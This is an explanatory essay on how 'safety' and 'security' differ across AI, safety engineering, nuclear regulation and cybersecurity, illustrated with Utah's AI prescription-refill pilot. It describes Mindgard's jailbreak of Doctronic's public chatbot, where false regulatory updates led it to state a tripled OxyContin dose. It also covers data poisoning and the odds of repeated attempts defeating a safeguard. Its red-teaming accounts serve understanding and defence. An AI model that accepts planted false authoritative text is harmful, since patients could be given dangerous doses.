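# Why "safety" and "security" mean different things in AI and cybersecurity

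## What the two words mean and who disputes them

Safety and security both mean protection from harm, but many specialists divide them by intent. Safety concerns accidents and other unintended harm, while security concerns attacks, sabotage and other deliberate harm. Others draw the line elsewhere or not at all, and people who use the words differently now work on the same artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Research on deliberate attacks may be called "AI safety". An activist who teaches journalists to resist hacking may call the work "digital safety", although a cybersecurity specialist would call it security. The choice of word has also become political. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

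### A wrong dose from a medical chatbot

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system, made by the New York start-up Doctronic, renew routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. In the pilot's first phase a licensed physician reviews every decision before it reaches a pharmacy, and in a second phase physicians would review decisions only afterwards, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. Some members objected that the company renewed prescriptions without seeing the patient, and KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* adds the concern that automatically renewed medicines can have side effects or interact with other drugs. None of these objections involved an attacker, and the board cited "critical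 safety and clinical reasons" for leaving refills to doctors. Utah's Department of Commerce refused to stop the pilot and also spoke of safety, saying that physician review meant the program was "operating safely at the standard of care".

Harm of this kind can occur without a broken part. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants took invented medical scenarios to chatbots. Only 43% made the right decision about what to do next. Two participants described the same life-threatening condition in slightly different words. The chatbot sent the one who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" to the emergency room and told the other to take aspirin and stay at home. In a separate study, chatbots treated 52% of emergency cases as less serious than they were. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, replied that the second study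 did not reflect how people use the product and that the first had used an older version. Both studies used hypothetical patients, but Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (2026) describes a real one. A 60-year-old man read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, and he ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. His blood bromide reached 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

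A chatbot can also give a dangerous dose because someone has tampered with it. Mindgard, a British firm that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tried this on Doctronic's public chatbot the month the Utah pilot began. Its researchers used jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), they fed the chatbot false regulatory updates, and it then stated the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the typical level for most adults.

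In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic and the state both replied that Mindgard had not tested the system that renews prescriptions in Utah. Doctronic added that false text in a chat does not change any prescription. Mindgard's founder said his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. The test therefore shows a weakness in the public chatbot, but it does not show whether anyone could have used that weakness to change a Utah patient's medicine.

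A wrong dose is equally dangerous to the patient in both cases. But a safety engineer would call the unsuitable renewal a safety problem and look for the conditions that allowed it. A cybersecurity specialist would call the false updates a security problem and ask who could send them and what the sender would gain. Many AI researchers would put both under AI safety. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, used both words in his reply to Axios, describing adversarial testing as part of the company's "security and clinical safety programs."

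### Hazards, threats and the thing to protect

A hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident without anyone intending harm. For example, the list of medicines that a chatbot may renew contains a hazard if two of the drugs interact badly. A threat is a possible source of deliberate harm, usually an adversary with a goal and some means, such as a person who wants opioids and knows how to forge a regulator's bulletin.

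An adversary is someone who deliberately tries to make a system fail or to misuse it, and who adapts to defences. Blokland and Reniers (2020), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, point out that the same accidents recur in different places, so people can learn from the statistics. Because attackers keep inventing new tactics, past frequencies are a weaker guide to attacks, and analysts turn to other tools such as game theory.

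The referent object is what somebody wants to protect. The term comes from the study of international security, where it usually means a state, a society or an individual. In the Doctronic case it could be the patient, the chatbot's hidden instructions or the public's confidence in vaccines, which Mindgard's researchers also got the chatbot to undermine.

Non-specialist writing often doesn't keep these terms distinct. The OECD's *AI Prescription Refill Program Sparks Safety Concerns in Utah* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor that does not represent the organisation's official views, files the pilot under "incident or hazard", which is close to the engineers' sense. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) reports that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, put "misuse" of AI chatbots at the top of its yearly list of health technology hazards,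 and calls this the industry's biggest "threat". ECRI meant patients relying on tools that nobody has validated for health care. In AI policy, "misuse" usually means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, so an official could easily take ECRI's warning to be about criminals.

Most confusions of this sort clear up once we ask what the speaker wants to protect, from what, and who should do the protecting. Utah's medical board wanted licensed doctors to protect patients from unsuitable renewals. Mindgard wanted the company to use layered defences and continuous testing to protect the chatbot, and the patients who depend on it, from manipulation. The third question is easy to forget, but much of the quarrel in Utah was about it. The board complained that nobody had consulted it, and KSL reports that the five people who oversee the program are AI specialists, none of them a doctor.

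### Where the words come from

"Safe" comes through Old French *sauf* from Latin *salvus*, which meant whole or unhurt. "Security" goes back to Latin *securus*, or untroubled, from *se* ("without") and *cura* ("care" or "worry"). It could also mean overconfidence, as when Hecate in *Macbeth* calls security "mortals' chiefest enemy". The older sense survives in "insecurity", which in ordinary English often means anxiety or a lack of confidence, so Blokland and Reniers recommend the rarer word "unsecurity" for a lack of protection.

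Neither word's root contains the idea of an attacker, and modern dictionaries do not clearly add it. *Security or Safety* (Bubnovskaia, Leonidova and Lysova, 2019) draws on the Oxford dictionary to say that safety involves creating protection from risks or dangers, while security is the state of being free from danger or threats. A reader could hardly infer the specialists' rule about intent from those definitions.

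Berling, Gad and colleagues write in *Translations of Security* (2022) that until the 1980s the concept of security was tied mainly to the nation state and the military, and concerned order, territory and war. Scholars then objected that this focus was too narrow and extended the concept to the environment, immigration and religion. This is the history of an academic field, and the word itself was never limited to those early concerns. The United States, for example, passed its Social Security Act, which set up old-age pensions, in 1935.

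### Languages with one word for both

German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Chinese *ānquán* each cover both safety and security. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) claims that English is one of the few languages to separate the two, though it gives no count. French also has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but the nuclear power and aviation industries use them in opposite ways. In nuclear power, *sûreté* means preventing accidents, and *sécurité* includes defence against malicious acts. In aviation, *sécurité* is about accidents, and *sûreté* is about bombs and hijackers.

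Translators and standards writers usually distinguish the two meanings by adding a qualifier. German standards use *funktionale Sicherheit* for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly, and *Informationssicherheit* for information security. German engineers also borrow the English words. In Spanish, the International Atomic Energy Agency writes *seguridad tecnológica* ("technological security") for safety and *seguridad física* ("physical security") for security. In Chinese, it keeps *ānquán* for nuclear safety and uses another compound, *ānbǎo*, for nuclear security.

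This works well in a technical standard, where each term has a written definition, but people tend to drop the qualifier in speeches and headlines. A translator who finds *ānquán* next to the Chinese term for AI has to choose an English word from the context. English readers may then think of product testing or of national defence when the Chinese author meant both or neither.

### What ordinary English speakers do

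Specialists could appeal to everyday usage in their disputes if it followed the division by intent. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016) checked such assumptions against how people use the words. They examined the nouns "risk", "safety" and "security" and the adjectives "risky", "safe" and "secure". Their data came from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of texts and transcribed speech, as Boholm's doctoral thesis, *Risk, language and discourse*, explains. They coded the vocabulary and grammatical constructions around each word to build what linguists call a behavioral profile, then compared the profiles.

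The profiles of "safety" and "security" overlapped but did not match, and the thesis describes the words as partial synonyms, both opposed to "risk". Boholm and colleagues concluded that everyday usage only partly confirms the distinctions specialists make. They consider a single definition extremely difficult because each noun has several widely used senses. Bubnovskaia and colleagues draw another contrast from the same study: "safety" often implies the means of protection, whereas "security" is about the actors. "Safety belt" and "security guard" fit this contrast, but "safety inspector" and "security camera" do not.

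Two other findings matter for measuring safety or security. Specialists mostly define risk as a quantity, but the word rarely has a numerical meaning in everyday English. People also often say "safer" or "more secure", which counts against treating either quality as all-or-nothing.

The study covers American English from before the current debate about AI. It records how people use the words rather than what listeners infer from them, so it can't support a claim that "security" makes an audience think of soldiers or makes a finance ministry more generous.

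Academic usage is also mixed. Bubnovskaia and colleagues analysed 1,157 works from 2004 to 2019, mostly in the social sciences, humanities and psychology, and counted how often various topics appeared with each word. Over the whole period, "safety" occurred with "health" 862 times and with "state" 828 times, while "security" occurred with "state" 310 times and with "health" 266 times. Each word appeared only slightly more often with the topic one would expect, and the sample excluded engineering and computer science, where the distinction matters most.

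Blokland and Reniers, who also found no commonly accepted definitions in the research literature, proposed their own. They start from the international standard definition of risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". Safety is then a condition in which negative effects on somebody's objectives are unlikely, and security is a condition in which *intentional* negative effects are unlikely. This makes security a part of safety, and a safety issue becomes a security issue once two parties have conflicting objectives and one of them sets out to harm the other's. The scheme makes the role of intent precise, but it is a proposal about how people should use the words. A government that regards security as the larger concern, with accident prevention as one part of it, has no reason to accept that security belongs under safety.

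### The communities that use the words

Berling and colleagues observe that governments increasingly call on experts who address the same objects while "speaking different disciplinary languages". This fairly describes the people who now work on AI.

Safety engineers design machines and industrial plants so that failures do not injure people or damage their surroundings. They generally use the word "safety" only for accidents and leave deliberate attacks to colleagues.

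Cybersecurity specialists protect computers, networks and data, and they start by assuming there is an attacker. Many of them would call it a security failure if a medical chatbot's confidential instructions leaked, even if no patient was harmed.

AI researchers use "AI safety" for a wide field that includes alignment (making a system pursue what its developers or users intend), deliberate misuse, and the possibility that people completely lose control of a system.

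Governments use both words, often in different departments. Medicines regulators talk about "safety", while "national security" means protecting the state and its interests, which is usually the job of the military, intelligence agencies and police.

Online platforms have "trust and safety" teams, which deal with abuse, fraud and harmful content. Much of this is deliberate, so the teams' name does not follow the division by intent.

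Activists who protect people from surveillance, hacking and online abuse disagree about whether to call the work digital security or digital safety. Some human-rights advocates prefer the term "human security", which treats individual people as the thing to be protected. The United Nations Development Programme gave the term its best-known definition in 1994, which included protection from hunger, disease and repression. Because repression usually comes from a state, an advocate who uses "security" in this sense may want to protect people from the institutions that a defence ministry means to protect.

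## How safety engineers separate accidents from malice

Safety engineers keep "safety" and "security" apart for a practical reason. To show that a brake or a chemical plant will rarely hurt anyone, they use what they know about how quickly parts wear out, how often operators make mistakes and how severe the weather gets. Mühlberg (2022) writes in *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* that designers expect such hazards to "behave within certain parameters". An intelligent adversary, however, looks for ways of using the system that the designers never considered.

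Evidence about how a system handles accidents says little about how it would handle attacks. A valve that has worked for thirty years can evidently cope with rust and careless operators, but nobody may ever have tried to sabotage it. If "safe" meant resistant to either accidents or sabotage, a manufacturer could truthfully call the valve safe, and a buyer could take that to mean it would resist sabotage. Separate words at least let the buyer ask whether the manufacturer has tested the valve against accidents or sabotage.

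For a long time, safety engineers left attackers out of their analyses. Paul (2015), in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)*, attributes the change to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010) describes the older boundary, which treats breakdowns, outside disturbances, software bugs and operator errors as accidental, and only the faults of people who intend harm as malicious.

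### Working backwards from the harm

To prevent accidents, engineers start from the harm and look for its causes. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) gives the example of air traffic control. The accident is a mid-air collision, but that depends partly on how alert the pilots are, which the control system can't govern. Engineers therefore choose a hazard that it can control, such as two aircraft coming within two miles of each other horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. They ask what could cause this hazard, then what could cause each of those events, and draw the answers as a "fault tree". Each branch ends in an event whose probability they can calculate or which they can't analyse further. Engineers first used the technique in the 1960s to reduce the risk of launching a Minuteman missile by mistake.

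The method covers more than broken parts, because a system can meet its specification and still injure someone. Rushby cites a study of faults that engineers found while testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of 197 faults with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, 3 were coding errors and 194 came from the specifications of functions and interfaces.

A safe system can also be unreliable. A nuclear reactor's protection program checks a series of readings and shuts the reactor down if certain combinations are out of range. A careless programmer might mark every reading as normal at the start, then check each one. If the program stalled halfway, a dangerous reading could stay marked as normal. A safer program marks every reading as dangerous at the start and clears each one only after checking it. If this program stalls, the reactor shuts down unnecessarily,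 which Rushby calls unreliable but not unsafe. The designers treat an unnecessary shutdown as harmless, but an attacker who wants to cut off a city's electricity might try to cause one.

### Absolute and relative harm

Some engineers have distinguished safety from security without relying on intent. *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (1992), by the British computer scientists Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson, separates them by the kind of harm a service could cause. Gleirscher and Kugele quote its definitions in *Assurance of System Safety* (2019). A service is safety-critical if its behaviour "could be sufficient to cause absolute harm" to resources for which its operator is responsible. It is security-critical if its behaviour could cause relative harm but could never be sufficient to cause absolute harm.

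Absolute harm is a loss in itself, such as an injury or a wrecked machine, while relative harm puts somebody at a disadvantage compared with a rival or an enemy. The failure of a safety-critical service can hurt people directly, whereas the failure of a security-critical service makes it easier for somebody else to hurt them.

We can apply these definitions to Utah's prescription system. If it renews a drug that reacts badly with another, the patient may fall ill without anyone intending harm, so the system is safety-critical. A separate archive that only stores patients' records would be security-critical. If it leaked a list of people who take opioids, the leak itself would injure nobody, but a burglar could use the list to choose which houses to break into. If an attacker got the prescription system to issue a triple dose, the injury would again result from what the system prescribed,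 so the system would still be safety-critical even though the attacker caused the error.

This sorts services by what they can cause, which is useful to a designer who doesn't yet know who will attack. But because of the word "never", no service can be both safety-critical and security-critical, so a system that prescribes drugs and also stores confidential records counts only as safety-critical. An operator could also make the problem look smaller by defining its responsibilities narrowly.

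### The SEMA grid

The branches of engineering that protect power stations and communication networks each have their own definitions of "safety" and "security". *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) reviews these definitions and sets out the main distinctions behind them in a grid. SEMA stands for system, environment, malicious and accidental. One axis separates malicious from accidental causes, and the other records where the harm comes from and what it affects. The examples below use an imaginary hydroelectric dam.

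| Direction of harm | Accidental cause | Malicious cause |
|---|---|---|
| From the environment to the system | Lightning knocks out the control room | A hacker disables the control room over the internet |
| From the system to the environment | A gate jams open and floods a village | An intruder opens the gate to flood the village |
| Within the system | A worn bearing wrecks a turbine | An employee plants software that wrecks a turbine |

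Some engineers divide safety from security by intent, while others divide them by the direction of harm. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for Chinese engineering terms, uses a distinction from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which safety concerns a system harming its environment and security concerns the environment harming the system. *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis* (2014) takes a similar view of safety but also includes damage to the system's own functions.

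Under both rules, the jammed gate is a safety problem and the hacker in the control room is a security problem. The rules give different results for the other two cases. If we go by intent, the intruder who floods the village is a security problem and the lightning is a safety problem. If we go by direction, these labels are reversed. So two engineers can both claim to follow "the" technical distinction and still classify the same event differently.

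Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet placed the definitions from power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications in their framework, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between the sectors. The differences can be large. Power grid operators traditionally call a network "secure" if it can survive the sudden loss of a line or a generator, usually caused by a storm or a breakdown. A nuclear engineer would classify the storm as a safety issue. The framework doesn't determine which usage is right, but both groups can use it to see that they are referring to different cells.

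### A fault that occurs once in a million operations

The best argument for treating accidents and attacks separately is based on probability. Software doesn't wear out, so its flaws don't cause failures at random. Rushby explains that a faulty program always fails when a particular combination of inputs and internal state occurs. Its failure rate, as engineers use the term, is the chance that ordinary use will produce that combination.

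Suppose one operation in a million triggers a fault, and the machine performs 10,000 operations a day. It will fail once every 100 days on average. If each failure costs $50,000, the fault costs an average of $500 a day, and a $1 million repair would pay for itself in about five and a half years. The owner can compare this with the price of insurance, or decide to accept the fault.

The expected number of accidents also depends on how many people use the machine and for how long. *How Often Will Random Faults Kill Someone?* (2014) compares rare faults with the length of a human life. Ninety years is about 789,000 hours, so someone who used the machine continuously for that long would have only a slightly better than even chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in a million hours. But a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would produce about one such fault every day. Safety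 engineers can account for this because the expected number of accidents rises in proportion to use.

Now suppose that an attacker finds the input that triggers the fault. If one operation in every thousand comes from the attacker, the machine fails ten times a day, a thousand times as often as before. If the attacker supplies every operation, it fails 10,000 times a day. Let *q* be the attacker's share of the operations. The chance that any one operation fails is then

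*q* + (1 − *q*) / 1,000,000.

Without an attacker, *q* is zero and the formula gives one in a million. But if even one operation in ten thousand is the attacker's, the attacker causes nearly all the failures, and it hardly matters how rare the fault was in ordinary use. We can't find *q* by testing the machine, because it depends on whether somebody wants the failure, knows how to cause it and can reach the machine.

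Making a fault rarer does little to stop an attacker. A redesign that reduced the trigger from one operation in a million to one in a billion would prevent 99.9% of accidental failures but none of those caused by someone who knew the new trigger. An attacker who didn't know it could try random inputs on a private copy of the machine. At a thousand tries a second, finding the trigger would take about 17 minutes on average at one in a million and about 12 days at one in a billion.

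Backup parts have a similar weakness. If two sensors fail independently, each once in a thousand operations, both fail together only once in a million. Safety analysts often excluded such combinations as too unlikely, but Langner (2017) objects that an attacker has good reason to manipulate several components together. Engineers also use voting circuits, which run a computation several times and take the majority result. Semiconductor Engineering's *Airbus A320 Recall* warns that under attack, faults may hit the voting circuit repeatedly.

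### Failure rates and worst cases

Safety engineers can estimate how often accidents happen, so they set limits on the probability. *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels* (Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues, 2012) describes how this works in civil aviation. Engineers sort possible failures into five categories of severity, from "catastrophic" to "no safety effect". Each category corresponds to a level of rigour in development, from A for the most demanding to E for the least. The scheme is based on an agreed maximum probability for each category, so the severity of a possible failure determines how hard engineers must work to prevent it.

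Severity alone isn't enough to assess the risk of an attack. Blanquart and colleagues point out that the likelihood of an attack depends on the attackers' motives, skills and means, and on what they can find out about the system's weaknesses. An aircraft can become less secure overnight because somebody publishes a flaw, even though the aircraft itself hasn't changed. Security analysts therefore often assume that the attacker will find the weakness, and ask how bad the consequences could be and what other defenses the attacker would face.

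Security engineers can consider likelihoods as well as worst cases. The aviation security method that Blanquart and colleagues describe rates threats on a five-step scale from "frequent" to "extremely improbable", and grades a defence by how many steps it lowers the threat. A defence that turns a frequent threat into an extremely remote one lowers it by three steps and gets a B. However, these ratings rest on judgements about what people will do.

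Safety engineers don't always have reliable probabilities either. Some critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. Rushby explains that after a period without failure, and with no other evidence, we can give only even odds that the system will run for as long again. Testing for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. Certifiers of the most critical software therefore have to rely mainly on its design, code reviews and experience with similar systems, and Rushby sees no basis for turning these into a failure rate. The one-in-a-million calculation is sound where engineers can measure how often the trigger occurs. For very rare software failures, they may know little more about the probability of an accident than about the probability of an attack.

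### Nuclear accidents and nuclear sabotage

Governments have built the distinction into nuclear law. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, covers accidents at civil power plants. Its members report on their own plants and review one another's reports at least every three years. Theft comes under a different treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980. A 2005 amendment extended it to the sabotage of nuclear facilities.

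The two fields also assess risk differently. Safety analysts estimate how often an accident would damage a reactor's core, and a common target for existing plants is less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Security planners start from a "design basis threat", which describes the worst attack a plant must be able to defeat, including the attackers' numbers, their weapons and any help from an insider. The government sets the upper limit of this threat by deciding which attackers the operator must handle and which are left to the police or the army.

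Countries divide responsibility for nuclear safety and security differently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation each oversee both. France has traditionally assigned accident risks to its nuclear safety authority and protection against malicious acts to the ministry responsible for energy.

Safety and security rules on sharing information are harder to reconcile. When operators find a fault at a nuclear plant, their country can report it to an international system that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, so that other plants can correct the same weakness. A report about a gap in a plant's defences could help a saboteur, so security staff share it only with people who need to know.

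This secrecy can make accidents worse. After 11 September 2001 the US nuclear regulator ordered plants to prepare for losing large areas to explosions or fire, and kept the details confidential. Equipment that cools a reactor after an attack on its power supply can also cool it after a tsunami. Japan's regulator learned of the US measures but didn't pass them on to Japanese operators. In 2012 the Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima disaster concluded that the accident might have been preventable if the regulator had passed them on and the operator had adopted them.

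The IAEA has tried to bring the two fields closer together. Its 2006 safety principles asked countries to design safety and security measures so that neither undermines the other. Its 2022 glossary covers both nuclear safety and nuclear security, while the earlier edition covered safety and radiation protection. The new glossary still defines safety and security separately. In *Safety Versus Security*, Clements and StJohn-Green (2023) give a reason to keep the distinction, warning that the industry's "Safety-First" culture can lead people to overlook the differences at a time when programmable controls are giving criminals new opportunities. They argue that computer security has become vital to safety, and that safety analysis can show security staff what most needs protecting.

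### Why some engineers want to analyse both together

Safety engineers traditionally left out attackers, but their methods can include them. An analyst who asks what could bring two aircraft too close together can list "forged radio message" as a possible cause alongside "broken transponder". Rushby suggested that engineers could approach security the same way, by treating the unauthorised disclosure of information as the accident. Gleirscher and Kugele also see a principle common to both fields, "protection of an asset from an undesired event caused by an agent". The agent is an attacker in security and the system under study in safety.

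Rushby describes what can go wrong when a security team doesn't look for ordinary faults. A system for releasing certain weapons required many independent cryptographic codes. Analysts concluded that the probability of an accidental authorisation was below 2⁻⁴²⁹, which has more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point. But because of how the program compared the codes, every comparison would succeed if a single bit in the processor became stuck at zero. Longer codes would not have helped. A routine study of how the hardware could fail might have found the problem.

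Safety teams can make the opposite mistake by overlooking deliberate attacks. Many industrial plants have a separate "safety instrumented system", which shuts the plant down when pressure or temperature gets too high. Engineers calculate how often this system will fail by chance, but an attacker who can reprogram it can make it fail when the plant needs it. StJohn-Green (2019) argues in *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* that the first reported cyberattack on such a system shows how a lack of security can invalidate a safety case. In that attack, known as Triton, hackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Some of the controllers went into their safe state and shut down part of the plant, which led investigators to discover the intrusion.

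Engineers also dispute how different attacks are from natural faults. In a 2016 mailing list exchange, Chris Johnson cited coordinated attacks on independent components as one difference. Driscoll (2016) replied in *The Intertwining of Safety and Security* that he had seen three-way "Byzantine" failures happen several times a minute without any attacker. In these failures, a faulty component can appear differently to different observers. His observation is a good reason not to assume that parts fail one at a time. Attacks still differ from faults, because an attacker can look for another way in after an engineer fixes the first one.

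*Not All Anquan Is the Same* names STPA-Sec and FMVEA among several methods that analyse safety and security together. STPA-Sec treats a loss as a failure to keep a system under control, whether or not someone caused it on purpose, and analysts use it to find limits on the system's behaviour that would have prevented the loss. FMVEA starts from the standard engineering table of how each part can fail and with what effects, and adds the weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Both methods put accidents and attacks in the same document, but analysts still have to judge the attacker separately because neither method can supply the missing *q*.

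### When a safety rule conflicts with a security rule

A joint analysis of safety and security often finds conflicting requirements. Security staff want to install a software patch as soon as it appears, but safety engineers may have to test and certify the changed system first. An emergency maintenance password helps an engineer who must act quickly, but it also helps an intruder. Enforcing a weight limit can also reveal classified information. Rushby imagines an aircraft that can carry 20 tons and already holds 15 tons of unclassified cargo. If the loading system refuses one more ton, the person who asked can guess that classified cargo is using the remaining capacity.

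British law gives engineers no common standard for settling such conflicts. Menon and Vidalis explain that operators must reduce safety risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", while cybersecurity rules require "appropriate and proportionate" measures. Under the safety rule, operators can stop adding measures when the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth, but to judge this they need some idea of how likely the harm is. Menon and Vidalis also note that security breaches are more likely than accidents to go unnoticed. A company that relied on its own records could therefore spend too little on preventing attacks.

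The simplest example is a locked door. Staff must be able to leave an office building in a fire, and secret documents must stay inside. *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis* discusses what should happen if the power fails. The office doors should be "fail-safe" and let people out, while the doors of the document safes should be "fail-secure" and stay shut. The building can meet both requirements because they apply to different doors.

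A door is harder to design when it must both let people escape a fire and stop thieves. American fire codes allow some buildings to fit exits that sound an alarm and stay locked for 15 seconds after someone pushes them. The lock must release immediately if the sprinklers or smoke detectors go off, so a thief can avoid the delay by lighting a fire. A designer who treats fires and thefts as independent events would underestimate this risk, because the two would rarely coincide by chance.

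Cockpit doors pose the same problem. After 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced doors that pilots could lock against hijackers. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A door that opened more easily might have let the captain back in, but it would also have been easier for a hijacker to open. Europe's aviation regulator left the locks as they were and recommended that at least two crew members stay in the cockpit at all times.

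## How cybersecurity specialists define security against an adversary

*Computers at Risk* (1991), a report by the US National Research Council, sets out security as three requirements. Confidentiality means controlling who can read information. Integrity means that information and programs change only in ways that someone has authorised. Availability means that authorised users can get at the information and services they need. A password can keep strangers out of a company's payment system, but it can't stop a clerk whose job is to approve bills from approving a false one. Many companies therefore protect integrity by having different people order the goods, confirm the delivery and pay. This "separation of duty", one of the report's examples, is similar to the rule that two crew members stay in the cockpit.

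An AI system can fail on confidentiality, integrity or availability. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites attacks that extract sensitive training data from a model. If a hospital had trained the model on patients' records, such an attack would breach confidentiality. Attackers can damage integrity by adding false examples to the training data, so that a medical model later recommends the wrong drug. They can damage availability by flooding a chatbot with bogus requests until patients can't get an answer.

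How much each property matters depends on what people use the system for. The National Research Council gave the example of a typesetting system, which needs confidentiality if a company prints business secrets with it, integrity if a government publishes laws with it, and availability if a daily newspaper depends on it.

A breach of confidentiality alone can be costly. In late 2013 hackers stole personal information about 70 to 110 million people from the American retailer Target. Financial institutions spent $200 million replacing credit cards, according to the National Research Council's *At the Nexus of Cybersecurity and Public Policy* (2014).

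### An adversary who can try again

Accidents can damage the same three properties. A typing error can corrupt a bank record, and an earthquake can shut down a computer centre. Specialists consider the adversary when they decide what a system must withstand. In 1991 the National Research Council complained that plans for keeping computers running usually covered only natural disasters and accidents. It wrote that plans for malicious acts had to rest on "a model of a real adversary, not on a probabilistic model of nature."

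The Council compared two rules about availability. An ordinary rule might allow each terminal to be out of service for an average of less than 10 minutes a month. A security rule might require that nothing an ordinary user enters can stop the system from serving somebody else. A system that any user could crash might meet the 10-minute limit for years, until somebody started crashing it every day. The security rule prohibits that weakness from the start, but it doesn't cover a saboteur who cuts the telephone line. The operator needs a separate rule for each threat the system should resist, and has to revise these rules as attackers change their methods. Until shortly before 1991, most organisations' security policies didn't require protection against computer viruses, because viruses were uncommon.

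Defenders also have to stop every attempt, while an intruder needs to succeed only once. Suppose that a chatbot's safeguard blocks 99% of attempts to get around it, and that the attempts are independent of one another. Someone who tries *n* times has a chance of

1 − 0.99ⁿ

of succeeding at least once. That is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. A real adversary may need fewer, because people learn from their failures and change what they try next.

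The defender is in a better position if intruders are penalized for failing. The National Research Council pointed out in 2014 that intruders can keep trying if they face no penalty for a failed operation, and that they lose much of their advantage if they have to succeed by a deadline. If the chatbot's owner closed each account after five suspicious attempts, the chance of success per account would fall to about 5%. The attacker might open more accounts, so the owner would have to make that difficult too.

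### "Safe computing" in a report about security

The National Research Council's System Security Study Committee used the word "safe" in the title of its 1991 report, *Computers at Risk: Safe Computing in the Information Age*.

The committee defined security as "protection against unwanted disclosure, modification, or destruction of data", and the safeguarding of the systems themselves. This definition doesn't mention an attacker, although specialists plan for an intelligent opponent. "Unwanted" modification could include a clerk's typing error, and the committee did count preventing errors and omissions among the purposes of integrity rules.

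The committee also used "safety", for a related but separate idea. It described security, safety and reliability as parts of a system's "trustworthiness", which gives people confidence that the system will do what they expect. It worried about computers in medical and transport equipment, where a failure could kill people, and it thought it made no sense to deal with security and safety separately, because many of the same methods improve both. Still, it wanted the country's computers to have more safety, reliability "and, in particular, security".

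The National Research Council's main complaint about the US government was that its programs had concentrated on confidentiality and given little attention to integrity and availability. Confidentiality had the most developed rules, the Council explained, because the national security community had been willing to pay for them. Banks and other commercial users often needed protection against fraud more than a system for classifying secrets. So "security" could mean quite different work in an intelligence agency and in a bank, even when both agreed on the three properties.

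### What security specialists mean by safety

In factories and power stations, security specialists generally use "safety" as the engineers there do, to mean preventing injuries and physical damage. In these terms, the attack on the safety controllers of the Saudi petrochemical plant was a security failure, and it mattered so much because it put the plant's safety at risk.

Specialists who work on chatbots often use the terms differently. In *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, the security practitioner Thacker defined AI safety as preventing a model from "saying harmful things", such as explaining how to make a bomb or being racist. He used "AI security" as the overarching term for AI safety, alignment and the protection of models from theft and tampering. He wanted clearer labels so that people could find the right research, jobs and discussion groups.

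Thacker's scheme is convenient for a security team that handles every kind of report, but it removes the adversary from the definition of security. It counts a chatbot's racist reply to an innocent question as an AI security problem, even though nobody attacked the chatbot.

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by the direction of the harm, as some engineers do, but they also expect a security problem to involve a malicious outsider. They want people to define the terms explicitly because academics might campaign for "AI safety" rules, assuming these cover attacks, while officials used to the older distinction write rules that leave attacks out. Similarly, the US National Science Foundation's funding program on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems expressly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries.

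Other specialists regard AI safety as a vaguer field than their own. Axios interviewed experts for *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* in February 2025, soon after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute. It reported that they all agreed that AI security means protecting models from external threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoning, but disagreed about what AI safety means. Some wanted it to mean that a system works reliably, like a self-driving car that stops at red lights. Others included deepfakes, biased decisions and jailbreaks. Chris Sestito, the head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned against sorting problems too neatly into "bias" and "content", and counted keeping nuclear secrets out of models as part of AI safety.

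Agreement on "AI security" was probably less complete than this suggests. Thacker had already used the term for the whole field, and both experts Axios named work for security companies. But the interviews do show why jailbreaks cause so much confusion. People with a broad view of AI safety classify jailbreaks as a safety problem, although a jailbreak involves someone deliberately trying to defeat a safeguard.

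### Does a jailbreak matter if the answer is already public?

People often demonstrate a jailbreak by getting a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb. Qi and colleagues report that critics find this unimpressive because the answers are naive and impractical. The critics compare what happens when the jailbreak works with what happens when it fails. By that standard, a jailbreak makes little difference if the user could have found the same text with a search engine a minute later.

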